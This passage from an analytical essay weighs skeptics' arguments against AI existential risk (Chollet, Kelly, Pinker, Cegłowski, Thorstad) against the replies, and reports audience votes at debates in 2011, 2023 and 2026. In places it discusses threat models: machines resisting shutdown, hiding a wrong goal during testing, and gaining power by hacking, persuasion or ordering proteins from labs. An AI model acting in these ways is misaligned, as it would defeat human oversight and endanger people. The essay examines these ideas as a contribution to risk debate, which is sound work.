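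Chollet began with the "no free lunch" theorem, a mathematical result that no problem-solving method does better than chance when averaged over all possible problems. He concluded that general intelligence does not exist, and that human intelligence is specialized for being human, just as an octopus's is for being an octopus.

Yudkowsky replied with an example about coins. Suppose someone knows nothing about a coin, so its chance of landing heads could equally well be anything from 0 to 1. After M heads and N tails, she should give the next flip a (M + 1)/(M + N + 2) chance of landing heads. After four heads and no tails, that is 5/6. If all sequences of heads and tails were equally likely, this rule would do no better than guessing, as the theorem implies. But a real coin that has landed heads a thousand times is probably biased, and with enough flips the rule's estimate will approach the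 coin's true chance of heads, whatever it is. A person who can also spot repeating patterns, such as heads-tails-tails, has a more general method, and the theorem doesn't rule out methods that are more general still. Yudkowsky's reply is convincing because a dangerous machine would only need to work in a world with regularities, such as ours.

Chollet had a better argument that doesn't depend on the theorem. He thought intelligence comes from a brain together with a body, an upbringing and a culture, so improving the brain alone would achieve little. In his view, a clever child who grew up alone in the jungle wouldn't become a clever adult. He also argued that if brains mattered most, people with exceptionally high IQs would have taken over the world and solved its great problems, which they haven't.

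Yudkowsky answered that even the cleverest people have nearly the same brain as everyone else. Nobody has ever had a brain a hundred times larger or ten thousand times faster, so the careers of geniuses are little evidence of what such a brain could do. He argued that the failure of the smartest chimpanzees to build rockets doesn't prove that people can't walk on the Moon. Chimpanzees also depend on their bodies and surroundings, so that dependence can't by itself limit intelligence to the human level.

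There are also physical reasons to expect that intelligence can exceed the human level. A human head has to fit through the birth canal, and the limits on energy and signal speed mentioned earlier apply to brains but not to computers. Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence* discussed whether the laws of thermodynamics set a maximum for any intelligence made of neurons, and the scientists interviewed for it generally found the question worth considering. Such a maximum might not apply to a machine without neurons.

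Kelly objected that every known physical quantity is finite, so intelligence probably is too, and asked how anyone could know that people aren't already at the limit. In his 2016 talk *Superintelligence*, the web developer Maciej Cegłowski, a fellow skeptic, saw no reason to think people are near it. He wrote that the smartest possible mind might be twice as smart as a person or sixty thousand times as smart. Yudkowsky pointed out that a supernova's heat is finite too, so a finite intelligence could still be far beyond ours.

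His best evidence was AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go by playing against itself and in three days became far better than any person. AlphaGo Zero shows that a machine can sometimes do without the long human tradition that Chollet considered essential. But Go is an unusually favourable case, because the rules are fixed and a computer can play a complete game in moments and always determine who won.

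Most of science lacks these advantages, and Kelly built his strongest argument on this. He coined the word "thinkism" for the belief that only a shortage of intelligence holds back progress. Nobody can find out how cells age just by reading every existing paper and thinking, because the necessary experiments take months or years and a cell's metabolism can't be hurried. Physicists a thousand times cleverer than today's would still need a particle collider. Simulations help, but they are fast only because they leave things out, and someone has to check them against reality. Kelly accepted that AI would speed up discovery considerably, but he rejected the idea that a machine would cure cancer, or design a much better machine, on the day it appeared.

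Even Yudkowsky expected some loss of this kind. He guessed that if AI researchers could think 1,000 times faster, the field might progress only 50 times faster, and that giving the existing field computers 1,000 times faster would speed it up fivefold at most. A fiftyfold speedup would still produce 50 years of research in one year. Kelly's argument therefore works against advocates who imagined a takeover within days through new inventions. It is weaker against a machine that gains power by breaking into computers or persuading people, because neither requires waiting for cells to grow.

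Chollet also argued that an intelligence explosion has, in a sense, been going on for thousands of years. People use books, computers and institutions to build better books, computers and institutions, yet science advances at a steady pace. Physics, he wrote, made about as much progress from 1950 to 2000 as from 1900 to 1950. Cegłowski illustrated people's dependence on one another with the television comedy *Gilligan's Island*, whose castaways include a brilliant professor but can't build a boat. He thought that Intel's best chip designers, stranded on a desert island, would need centuries to make a microchip. The Berkman Klein Center's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence* (2025) reports a talk in which the Microsoft researcher Glen Weyl similarly argued that superintelligence has existed for thousands of years, in human society.

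Yudkowsky replied that the world economy has grown exponentially, not at a steady pace. He also recalled a chess game in which Garry Kasparov, then the world's best player, beat thousands of people who chose their moves together in an online forum. He inferred that many brains combine poorly when only speech connects them. He broadly agreed with Chollet about the pace of recent science, but blamed it on human bureaucracy, which he didn't expect to affect a single machine. That explanation may be right, but it is a guess, and the steady pace could equally come from problems getting harder.

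### Whether evolution has a direction

The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould spent much of his career attacking the common picture of evolution as a ladder from fish to reptiles to mammals to human beings. It is easy to add a rung for machines to this ladder. Gould argued that life began about as simple as it could be, so random change could spread only towards greater complexity, and that most living things are still bacteria.

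Kelly, who also published his essay on his blog as *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, extended the argument to intelligence. Every species alive today comes from an equally long line of successful ancestors, so cockroaches are as evolved as people. No one can rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse, an octopus and a gorilla by intelligence. A squirrel remembers where it has hidden thousands of acorns, which no person could do, but it is much worse than people at other things. Kelly concluded that "smarter than humans" is meaningless. He also expected a machine designed to do everything to do nothing very well, because engineering always involves trade-offs. He predicted hundreds of new kinds of mind, each better than people at some things and worse at others.

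None of the five premises of the early case depends on evolution having a direction. If it has none, that undermines some of the grander writing about the singularity, which presents superhuman intelligence as the next step in a story that began with bacteria. But machines can still improve, because companies and governments want capable ones and engineers discard the designs that perform badly. High speed wasn't a goal of evolution either, yet people set out to build fast machines, and Cegłowski himself noted that a motorcycle can outrun a cheetah.

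Kelly's denial that intelligence has a single scale matters more, because forecasts of an intelligence explosion often assume that a single quantity will grow. But a machine can be dangerous without being better than people at everything. In his talk, Cegłowski listed the six skills that Bostrom thought an AI would need to take over the world: improving its own intelligence, strategy, manipulating people, hacking, developing technology and making money. A machine that was excellent at these and very bad at other things would fit Kelly's description and still be a threat. Yudkowsky similarly replied to Chollet that people have nuclear weapons and octopuses don't, whatever one calls the difference.

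*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, a recent philosophy paper, develops this idea by rejecting the assumption that all intelligent beings can be ranked roughly from less to more intelligent. On this view, neither a brilliant result on an IQ test nor a silly mistake shows how capable a machine is in general. A skeptic who discounts AI's test results for this reason should also stop citing its blunders as proof that it is harmless.

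Kelly ended by conceding that he could be wrong and that a superhuman AI was a remote possibility worth considering. He also wrote that people should design AIs with values that match their own.

### Whether intelligence brings a will to power

The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker used evolution differently. In *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating*, Pinker (2015) accepted that thinking is computation carried out by physical parts and that a machine could therefore be intelligent, but he doubted that it would want to conquer anyone. In a passage quoted in Edge's *Fear our new robot overlords* (2016), he wrote that people who fear AI project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. In another passage, quoted in the introduction to his *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, he argued that despots and serial killers result from natural selection acting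 on testosterone-sensitive circuits in one species of primate, and are not an inevitable feature of intelligent systems.

Pinker argued that cleverness and ambition often occur together in the minds people know best because those minds come from natural selection, which is competitive. AI comes from design, so he thought its makers could build the cleverness without the ambition. *Pinker on machine intelligence safety* (2016), a post on the blog On Memetics, objected that he had forgotten cultural evolution, in which machines also compete because people copy the successful ones and abandon the rest.

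Pinker is right about the films in which robots resent their masters, and he agrees with the early advocates more than he seems to realise. His claim that goals are extraneous to intelligence is the orthogonality thesis in different words, and Yudkowsky had warned in 2006 against predicting machines by imagining oneself in their place. But advocates expected machines to seek power because it is useful, not because they would enjoy it. Omohundro's chess robot would resist being switched off even if it had no desire to dominate anyone. Similarly, people have wiped out many species they had no wish to dominate, by clearing land they wanted for something else.

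So this version of Pinker's argument doesn't address instrumental convergence. Commenters on *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling*, most of them admirers of Pinker's books, made the same complaint, and one wondered whether he had never read about the idea.

In a passage reproduced in ArtsJournal's *Afraid The Robots Will Take Over?*, Pinker also considered a machine that pursues a single goal, such as making paperclips, and ignores every other goal, including not turning people into paperclips. He called it "artificially stupid" and said that no technologically sophisticated society would invent such a machine and put it in charge.

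As a claim about intelligence, this conflicts with what he wrote elsewhere. If intelligence is the ability to find new ways to reach a goal, a machine that turns the world into paperclips is highly intelligent. But the objection is serious as a claim about engineers. Engineers test what they build, customers complain, and a product that ignores most of what its users want doesn't usually stay on the market. A machine that understood people well enough to outwit them would also understand what they meant.

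Advocates reply that a machine can understand a wish without wanting to fulfil it, and that a machine with the wrong goal has reason to behave well during testing. Whether engineers would notice the wrong goal in time depends on how well their tests work, and Pinker gave no evidence about that. The early advocates had little evidence either, because there was nothing yet to test.

Cegłowski attacked instrumental convergence more directly. He argued that intelligence doesn't make everyone seek power or self-improvement, because the smartest person he had ever met was a roommate who lay around smoking cannabis and playing *World of Warcraft*. He also thought that complex minds probably have complex motives, so a paperclip machine might spend its time writing poems about paperclips.

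Cegłowski's lazy roommate is a counterexample to the claim that all intelligent agents seek power, but Bostrom claimed only that many probably would. It is also unclear how much we can infer about a machine from a lazy person. People get tired, bored and satisfied, and they have many competing goals, whereas companies want machines that finish the job. The example works best as a reminder that planning hard towards a distant goal is a specific trait, which an intelligent machine might lack unless someone had a reason to build it in.

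### Science fiction, religion and failed prophecies

Science fiction gave the public most of its images of dangerous machines. Yudkowsky wrote that when he told drivers he worked on something to do with AI, half of them mentioned Skynet, the computer system in the *Terminator* films. Experts also linked AI risk to science fiction. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) quotes a panel that the main American association for AI research set up in 2009. Its members were skeptical of an intelligence explosion and of "the radical views expressed by futurists and science-fiction authors".

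The association with science fiction is a sensible reason for caution, because people tend to find things likely when they can easily imagine them, and familiar, vivid stories are easy to imagine. Someone who has seen many films about robot rebellions should therefore set aside the feeling that one is plausible and examine the argument's premises. But the association doesn't make any of those premises false. Novelists described journeys to the Moon before anyone made one. The number of doubters who mention science fiction in surveys also has no bearing on whether they are right.

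Skeptics also compared belief in the singularity to religion. Horgan ended his 2008 article by calling the singularity "a religious rather than a scientific vision" (quoted in The Dish's *The Singularity*, 2008), and he borrowed the phrase "the rapture for nerds" from the novelist Ken MacLeod. Some Christians believe that at the rapture Jesus will carry the faithful up to heaven. The magazine's introduction to the issue had a similar title, *Waiting for the Rapture*. Kelly compared believers to the cargo cults of the Pacific islands, whose members waited for wartime aircraft to return with more goods.

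Cegłowski developed the comparison in most detail in a talk to web developers in Zagreb in October 2016. Unlike many critics, he first set out the argument he was attacking, in six premises, and called several of them easy to accept. He then distinguished two ways of judging a strange idea. In his example, people in robes come to the door and announce that a UFO will arrive in two years. A listener who takes the inside view examines their arguments and may be unable to find a mistake after an hour. If she takes the outside view, she notices that they live in a remote compound and speak in unison, and concludes that they are a cult.

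Several of his inside arguments use jokes to make a serious point. He said that Stephen Hawking couldn't have talked a cat into a carrier, and that Australian soldiers with machine guns failed to defeat a population of emus in the 1930s. These examples show that intelligence doesn't guarantee control in every encounter, but they are less reassuring about the long run, given what people have done to other species. He also said that programmers can't even build a secure webcam, so they have no hope of giving a self-improving machine reliable values on the first attempt. Yudkowsky could have made this argument too, because it gives reason to doubt that the problem can be solved, but no reason to think it won't arise.

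Cegłowski's remark about actual AI has held up better. He observed that progress was coming from training fairly simple networks on huge amounts of data, and that such a network has no obvious part that a machine could keep adjusting to make itself smarter. Networks of this general kind led to the AI systems of the 2020s. They became far more capable than he suggested, but mostly because people trained larger ones, not because a program rapidly rewrote itself.

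He thought that, from the outside, belief in superintelligence looked like a religion, with an all-knowing, all-powerful being, the prospect of salvation or damnation, a call for immediate action and a need for money. He counted four ways in which a friendly superintelligence was supposed to make people immortal. He also thought the belief was bad for its believers, because it made young programmers feel responsible for trillions of future lives and gave rich men an excuse to seek power.

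Some of this is fair criticism of the culture he saw in Silicon Valley, but it is weak evidence about machines, for the reason Yudkowsky gave when Horgan called the singularity escapist. Cegłowski also claimed that anyone persuaded by AI risk must also accept uploading, immortality and the conquest of the galaxy. None of these is among the five premises, and someone who found all three absurd could still worry that a powerful machine might have the wrong goal.

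The record of failed predictions is better evidence, because it doesn't depend on anyone's motives. Horgan noted that Minsky and Herbert Simon, another founder of AI, had predicted half a century earlier that computers would exceed human intelligence within a generation. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* (2010) cited Kurzweil's 2005 prediction that by 2010 computers would disappear into clothing and write images directly onto people's retinas. Myers suspected futurists of choosing dates just far enough away that nobody would remember to check.

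The rule from Yudkowsky's coin example gives a rough idea of how much such a record should count. If ten similar forecasts have failed and none has succeeded, the next one has a 1/12 chance, or about 8%. That is low enough to justify doubting a confident prophet, but too high to ignore when the danger is to everyone alive. The result also depends on which forecasts are counted. A list of predicted apocalypses is much longer than a list of predicted machines, and it contains only failures, since nobody would be left to record a correct prediction of human extinction. AI forecasts that missed their dates are evidence about timing, but much weaker evidence about whether the predicted AI will ever be built. By 2026 computers were doing a great deal that had once seemed to require a human mind.

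Cegłowski opened with the story of the physicists who, before the first atomic test in 1945, calculated whether it might set the atmosphere on fire and found a satisfactory margin of safety. He used the story to introduce the idea of a runaway reaction, and said the physicists could trust their answer because they understood the relevant laws fairly well. Nobody had comparable laws for intelligence. He concluded that AI risk was "string theory for computer programmers", interesting to think about but impossible to test. But without a calculation like the physicists', nobody can report a margin of safety for AI.

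Within three months of the talk, MIRI published Matthew Gray's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017), which goes through Cegłowski's points in order. Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026) recommended the talk to readers almost ten years after he gave it, so people who campaign about AI risk still need an answer to it.

Some people who argue that AI is dangerous have questioned the skeptics' motives in return. Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, sorted objections to AI risk into six groups: priorities, technical matters, AI safety itself, ethics, bias and miscellaneous. The technical group, the largest, includes the claim that superintelligence is impossible and Pinker's claim that a drive for control has to be programmed in. The list is useful because it separates people who reject a premise from people who accept the danger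 but think other work is more urgent.

Yampolskiy also sorted the skeptics into people with no expertise, people with the wrong expertise, people whose profession makes them habitual doubters, people who don't know the literature and people with money at stake. He complained that the public listens to psychologists and web developers, but a web developer's argument about cats is no weaker because of the person's profession. He also compared the denial of AI risk to the denial of climate change. This is unfair to the early skeptics, because climate scientists have measurements going back more than a century, while Yampolskiy conceded that the evidence of danger from future superintelligent machines isn't as strong as the evidence about existing systems.

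### Diminishing returns

The philosopher David Thorstad (2024) made the most careful version of the objection about speed in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. He granted, for the sake of argument, most of what other skeptics dispute, including that general intelligence is a meaningful idea and that machines may approach human intelligence. He argued against the claim that self-improving machines would then quickly become many times more intelligent than people.

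He began with how fast intelligence would have to grow. If it grew by 2% a year, it would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold. If it doubled every two years, as the number of transistors on a chip used to, it would take twenty years. In a model of Bostrom's, intelligence grows a thousandfold in just under 18 months and then heads for infinity. Growth can appear to follow such a curve for a while. World population grew so quickly in the twentieth century that, in a model published in 1960, it became infinite in 2026. Demographers now expect it to level off at around 11 billion.

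Thorstad's main reason for expecting AI to slow down is that good ideas get harder to find. He compared research to fishing in a pond, where people catch the easiest fish first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States, but by the 2000s it produced less than one. The productivity of chip research fell by a factor of eighteen from 1971 to 2014, and chips kept improving only because the industry spent so much more on them. An AI doing research might read faster and forget less than a human, but the remaining ideas would be just as hard to find.

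He added that one slow step can hold up everything else. If nine-tenths of a process can be sped up without limit and the rest can't be sped up at all, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. Factories and power plants take time to build, and transistors are already only about ten times as wide as an atom.

In his answer to Horgan, Yudkowsky used the number k for how much each improvement helps a machine find the next. Thorstad's fishing example implies that k falls as the easy improvements run out. Suppose k starts at 1.5 and falls by 10 percent each time. The improvements grow until the fifth, which is about 2.7 times as large as the first, and then they shrink. Together they still add up to about twenty times the first one. Diminishing returns can therefore prevent an endless explosion but still allow a dangerous one that leaves people behind. Whether that happens depends on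 how large the first improvement was and how quickly the rest followed.

Thorstad's final reason is that computers have become much more powerful without becoming proportionately more intelligent. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers had become 33 million times as intelligent. In chess, Go, weather forecasting and protein folding, exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in performance. Kelly had gathered similar answers seven years earlier. When he asked Kurzweil for evidence that AI was improving exponentially, Kurzweil said that each further level of ability takes exponentially more effort, so ability rises one level at a time.

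How much this proves depends on the choice of scale. Chess and Go ratings use the Elo system, in which a player with a 400-point lead is expected to score about ten times as much as her opponent. If a program gains 400 points a decade, its rating rises linearly, while its advantage over a fixed human opponent grows tenfold each decade. Both descriptions are correct, but neither measures how much power a higher rating would bring outside the game. Thorstad was right to ask advocates what they meant by a machine a thousand times as intelligent as a person, but the same uncertainty about how to measure intelligence makes it hard to say that progress is slow.

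Thorstad was more successful against the arguments for an intelligence explosion. Chalmers had suggested that a more intelligent designer always builds a proportionately more intelligent machine. His example was Alan Turing, who was only somewhat more capable than an average person but designed a computer, while most people design nothing of the kind. Thorstad replied that this is a single case from the earliest days of computing, when the easy ideas were still available. The example also conflates intelligence with skill at design, since some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was and couldn't have done his work.

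Bostrom proposed that the speed of AI progress equals the effort and skill applied to improving AI, divided by the difficulty of improving it. If effort is high and the difficulty stays low, the result is an intelligence explosion. Thorstad accepted this formula but found little evidence that the difficulty would stay low. Bostrom's examples, such as training a program on a whole library instead of a small database, show that some quick improvements are available, but not that they would continue through a thousandfold increase in intelligence.

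Thorstad concluded that advocates have the burden of proof and haven't met it. That is a strong reason to doubt that an intelligence explosion will probably happen, but it isn't enough to show that the possibility is safe to ignore. Some versions of the early case also don't depend on an explosion. None of the probabilities that Carlsmith multiplied was for a sudden leap in intelligence, and many copies of a machine only somewhat better than people could be hard to control.

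### Popular counterarguments since 2022

The best-known objections changed once AI became a political subject. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) analyzed the three objections they considered most popular in the media: that talk of extinction distracts from present harms, that human frailty is the real problem, and that people would have many chances to intervene before a disaster. None of the three concerned the complexity of the brain or the direction of evolution. These three arguments had appeared mostly in newspapers and blogs and received little attention from philosophers, so Swoboda and colleagues rewrote each one as a series of premises and a conclusion. Risto Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk.

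In their reconstruction, the distraction argument begins with the claim that talking about existential risk has four effects. It increases excitement about AI and investment in it, lets technology executives dominate the discussion while they call for self-regulation, lets companies direct attention to the future, and leads politicians to write laws for systems that don't yet exist. According to the argument, if such talk has these effects, it draws attention away from harms such as misinformation, biased decisions and the loss of privacy.

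Swoboda and colleagues found no evidence for the first effect. Investment in generative AI had grown almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they thought ChatGPT was a simpler explanation for both the investment and the worry. More investment could also pay for work on present and future problems at once. They noted that many academics, politicians and members of civil society had signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk alongside executives.

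Their criticism is fair to the argument as they reconstructed it, which depends on empirical claims about cause and effect. But the worry about distraction is older than ChatGPT, and Horgan and Cegłowski could raise it without showing that AI companies benefited. Horgan did so in 2008, and Cegłowski quoted a warning that if everybody contemplates the infinite instead of fixing the drains, many will die of cholera.

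Kelly's version is the hardest to dismiss because it accepts that the danger is real. He wrote that an asteroid could destroy civilisation, so it makes sense to support a foundation that looks for asteroids, but not to let the possibility of an impact govern policy on climate change, space travel or cities. He put superhuman AI in the same category. The comparison is reasonable for someone who thinks, as he did in 2017, that such a machine is very unlikely. But astronomers can estimate how often large asteroids hit the Earth, and Kelly had no such estimate for AI.

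## Debates and talks that measured the audience before and after

Some organisers of debates and talks asked the audience the same question before and after it heard the arguments, which gives a record of changed minds that the skeptics' essays lack. They did this at a New York trading firm in 2011, at a public debate in Toronto in 2023 and at a book talk at Harvard in 2026. Only the trading firm's debate belongs to the early period, because by 2023 millions of people had used a chatbot.

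### Jane Street, June 2011

Jane Street Capital, a trading firm, invited Yudkowsky and Hanson to continue their 2008 blog argument before a private audience. Yudkowsky defended the motion that the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of the world than the first movers in the farming and industrial revolutions did. Hanson opposed it. Hanson and Yudkowsky's book includes a transcript of the debate, which lasted about ninety minutes.

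Yudkowsky began by asking who knew how his institute's idea of the "singularity" differed from Kurzweil's. Few people raised their hands, so many in the audience could have made the same mistake as Horgan. He then said he expected a small team of programmers to find some deep new insights and, working in a basement, build an AI clever enough to rewrite itself.

Hanson compared this to a James Bond villain whose private island out-invents the rest of the world. He said that each of the biggest changes in history had given its first movers a smaller advantage than the one before. The first humans displaced their rivals completely, because other species couldn't copy them. About half of the spread of farming came from farmers taking new territory, and half from their neighbours copying them and interbreeding with them. Edinburgh gained something from being early in the Industrial Revolution,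 but it didn't take over the world.

Much of the debate was about what makes a brain powerful. Yudkowsky thought it was the design, while Hanson thought it was the content, the huge number of particular things a mind knows. Yudkowsky guessed from what cognitive scientists already understood that about ten major insights remained, and certainly not a thousand. Hanson compared a mind to New York, which is a great city because of thousands of small details, and doubted that a better-planned city in the desert would draw people away from it. Yudkowsky answered that intelligence is more like a car, a machine with a design and a function. He said a human brain is only about four times as large as a chimpanzee's, but four chimpanzees can't compete with one person. Hanson attributed this to people's ability to accumulate culture, which would not require any great difference in design.

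One audience member raised the objection that Kelly later called thinkism. He said a machine a million times smarter than a stock exchange would still have to trade at the exchange's speed, and would need mines and factories before it could build a tank. Yudkowsky asked him to imagine two aliens watching the first humans. One says that people will never make much, because their brains have no access to ribosomes, the parts of a cell that build proteins. People got around this limit by inventing factories, and Yudkowsky expected a machine to find its own way around our limits. It could, for example, email a DNA sequence to a laboratory and receive the proteins three days later. But to a mind running a million times faster than a person's, those three days would feel like about 8,000 years, so the machine would still have a long wait.

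Hanson did not dispute this. He said he would fear any box with as much mental capacity as the rest of civilisation, but asked how the box would get it. He even described one route to a sudden takeover that he found believable. A computer copy of a human brain would be useless until it was fully correct, and then it would work as well as a person. If computing was cheap by then, the first team to succeed could run many copies.

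He also said at the start that there was a chance Yudkowsky was right, and that somebody ought to be working on the problem. He disputed only how likely it was. In his closing remarks, Yudkowsky noted that they had not discussed whether slower, more widely shared growth would also be bad for people, whose brains nobody can upgrade. A listener could therefore vote against the motion and still worry about extinction, or vote for it and expect the winner to treat people well.

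The audience voted on slips of paper. Yudkowsky led 45 to 40 before the debate, and Hanson led 33 to 32 afterwards. These are almost certainly numbers of people rather than percentages, because the moderator counted the slips and announced that "for" had lost thirteen and "against" had lost seven. On this reading, the total fell from 85 votes to 65, the margin moved six votes toward Hanson, and Yudkowsky's share of the vote fell from 53% to 49%. If the figures were percentages, the undecided would have grown from 15% of the room to 35%, and the margin would have moved six points. On either reading, the number of people taking a side fell by much more than the margin changed.

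Hanson's win depended on about two ballots. Neither side gained votes overall, so he may not have converted anybody. If both sides had lost voters at the same rate, Yudkowsky would have lost about eleven and Hanson about nine, and Yudkowsky would still have been ahead.

The moderator thought the missing votes meant that more people were undecided, and Hanson told the audience that they should be. A commenter on *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011*, an online discussion of the ninety-minute debate, guessed that many of them had become less sure of their own side after properly hearing the other for the first time. But the moderator had asked only for votes for and against, so the count could not distinguish people who had become less certain from people who had left early or forgotten to hand in a slip. The moderator also collected the second vote before the closing statements and called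 the tally "highly unscientific".

### The Munk Debate, June 2023

On 22 June 2023, the Munk Debates, a public debate series in Toronto, debated the motion that AI research and development poses an existential threat. Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark argued for it. Bengio had shared the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, for his work on neural networks, and Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, had helped lead a call to pause AI development. Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell argued against it. LeCun had shared the same prize and was the chief AI scientist at Meta, and Mitchell studies AI and complex systems at the Santa Fe Institute. Most of the people in the audience were not experts.

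The audience voted by phone before the speeches, and 67% supported the motion. The organisers also asked people whether they might change their minds, and 92% said yes.

Before the debate, its moderator, Rudyard Griffiths, interviewed the speakers for the Canadian news site The Hub (2023). Tegmark described three ways AI could wipe people out. A machine might pursue a goal that conflicts with human ones. Someone who wants to kill as many people as possible might get hold of an obedient machine. Finally, companies, armies and countries that let AI make their decisions might outcompete those that don't, until people control nothing and nobody needs them. This last route doesn't depend on a sudden leap in ability, so Hanson's and Thorstad's objections have little force against it.

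LeCun called safety an engineering problem. He told Griffiths that nobody has yet invented a machine with human-level intelligence, so asking how to make one safe is like asking for a safe turbojet in 1930. He expected engineers to start with weaker systems that they could switch off, make them gradually smarter, and give up if they couldn't make them safe. He compared this to nuclear-powered cars, which people seriously considered in the 1950s but dropped as too dangerous. Like Pinker, he traced the wish to dominate to evolution, saying that baboons and chimpanzees have it because they live in hierarchies, while orangutans lack it because they don't.

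The comparison with turbojets works if a dangerous AI reveals its faults while it is still weak. A faulty engine doesn't hide its fault from the people testing it, but according to the early case, a machine with a wrong goal would have reason to. LeCun had proposed a design for machines that people could control. He admitted that nobody had built it and that he didn't know whether it would work, but said it was why he wasn't worried. He also predicted that language models like ChatGPT would disappear within five years. They were still very widely used at the end of 2026, a year and a half before the five years were up.

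Mitchell denied that the kind of machine Tegmark feared was possible in the foreseeable future. She argued that it makes no sense to imagine a machine that is smarter than people in every way but lacks the common sense to understand what they are asking for. If someone told it to fix climate change, it would know they didn't want it to kill everyone. She thought a terrorist could already find instructions for weapons without AI, and that society is so complex that any small group would find it hard to destroy. She called the fear of extinction ungrounded speculation and said it distracted people from harms such as disinformation.

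According to one commenter on a discussion of the debate, Tegmark and Bengio missed a chance to give the standard reply, that a machine could understand a wish and still not care about it. If the audience didn't hear that reply, the vote can't show whether they would still have found the objection convincing after hearing it.

The discussion followed an essay by von Wendt (2023), *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*. Von Wendt supported the motion and had expected his side to win easily. He noticed that Bengio and Tegmark agreed about almost everything, while their opponents contradicted each other. LeCun thought that superhuman AI was possible and that people would keep it under control, but Mitchell thought it was too far away to matter. Von Wendt speculated that this disagreement helped the opponents, because LeCun looked like a moderate next to Mitchell. He also thought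 that Mitchell's arguments, such as that people have always been afraid of new technology, were familiar to everybody, while Bengio and Tegmark's were hard to follow for anyone new to them.

The motion did not specify how likely a danger has to be before it counts as a threat. Von Wendt reported that Tegmark put the risk above 10%, while LeCun compared it to the risk of an asteroid wiping people out, which Tegmark put at one in a hundred million. The two estimates differ by a factor of at least ten million. A listener who thought the risk was 2% could reasonably have voted either way. Experts' estimates were also easy to misread. Von Wendt first reported Bengio's estimate of existential risk as 10 to 50%, but Bengio wrote in to explain that this was the chance of superhuman AI, and that it came from a show of hands among researchers at a workshop.

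Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who also supported the motion, thought the two sides had talked past each other in five ways. One was whether to count people's efforts to solve the problem when judging the threat. LeCun said there was no threat because engineers would deal with it, while Bengio and Tegmark said people had to admit there was a threat so that engineers would. Byrnes compared this to fire in a city. An outside observer sees that fires rarely spread and concludes that they aren't a serious problem, while the fire chief, who helps keep them from spreading, thinks about them all the time. The two might agree on every fact about fire and still vote differently on whether it is a threat.

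Byrnes also complained that all four speakers kept changing the subject. They argued about whether language models would soon reach human-level intelligence, although the motion mentioned neither language models nor a date. He wrote that if astronomers discovered a giant meteor due to hit the Earth in 2123, nobody would object to calling it an existential threat. The speakers also argued about which policies would be good, although someone can think alcoholism is a terrible problem without wanting to ban alcohol. Mitchell argued that the subject was a distraction, which assumes the motion is false, because if there is a real chance that AI will kill everyone, the subject deserves attention however many other problems there are. Byrnes also thought both sides chose their words partly to make their own position sound like the respectable one.

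Byrnes then asked what would change each opponent's mind. He thought LeCun would be persuaded by a technical argument that LeCun's proposed design would produce a machine that ignored human interests. Mitchell might be persuaded by the point that nobody should be 99% sure that such AI is more than thirty years away, since deep learning, the method behind ChatGPT, was an obscure corner of AI research thirty years before the debate.

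Mitchell had also asked for scientific evidence, and Byrnes answered with an example. If astronomers saw a fleet of alien spaceships getting closer every year, nobody could produce a tested mathematical model of the danger, but it would be absurd to call the danger negligible. This is a good answer to anyone who insists on a model, as Cegłowski nearly did when he contrasted AI with the first atomic test. It works less well as an analogy, because everyone in the example can see the spaceships, while in 2023 nobody could point to a superhuman machine with goals of its own.

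The voting system failed after the speeches, so the organisers asked people to vote by email, and three different results have circulated. A video of the debate showed support for the motion falling from 67% to 61%. The organisers' later tally was 64%, which commenters and Global Nerdy's *The Munk Debate on AI R&D*, a blog post from the following week, reported as a four-point gain for the skeptics. The results page, Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023), gives a three-point swing. The three- and four-point figures are compatible if the organisers rounded. For example, a fall from 67.4% to 63.6% is 3.8 points, but the rounded percentages are three points apart. Three points is the organisers' own figure and the best one to use.

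Nobody outside the organisation knows how many people sent the email, and a swing this small could come entirely from differences in who sent it. If nobody changed their mind, but 50% of the skeptics and only 44% of the motion's supporters voted again, support would still have fallen from 67% to 64%.

It is also hard to say how many people changed their minds during the debate. Six days later, Munk Debates (2023) announced that only 3% of the audience had done so, but that figure was the net change in each side's total. If 13% of the audience had moved to the skeptics' side and 10% had moved the other way, the totals would also have shifted by three points, even though almost a quarter of the room had changed sides.

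### Harvard, March 2026

The Harvard event avoided this problem because its organisers could match each person's two answers. On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, spoke for about 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, using counterarguments he had collected from colleagues and people who work on AI safety. Kestin asked, for example, whether language models might be easier to align with human values because they learn from human writing. The audience then asked questions for another 13 minutes.

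*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience, conducted by the event's speaker and his interviewer. They asked how likely it was that future AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, assuming that nobody outside the AI companies did much to stop them. People chose one of seven ranges, such as 5–20% or 40–60%. Of about 180 people who came, 129 answered beforehand, 113 afterwards, and 89 both times.

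Among those 89, the mean estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates, six lowered them and 54 gave the same answer twice. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but it is a less reliable measure of the change because Kestin and Soares treated each answer as the middle of its range. The median could therefore only stay where it was or jump to the middle of another range, and a few people changing ranges can be enough to move it by 20 points.

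The result depended on how much people had already heard about the subject:

| Familiar with the arguments | People | Rose | Same | Fell | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 9 | 6 | 0 | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 12 | 16 | 3 | +10 |
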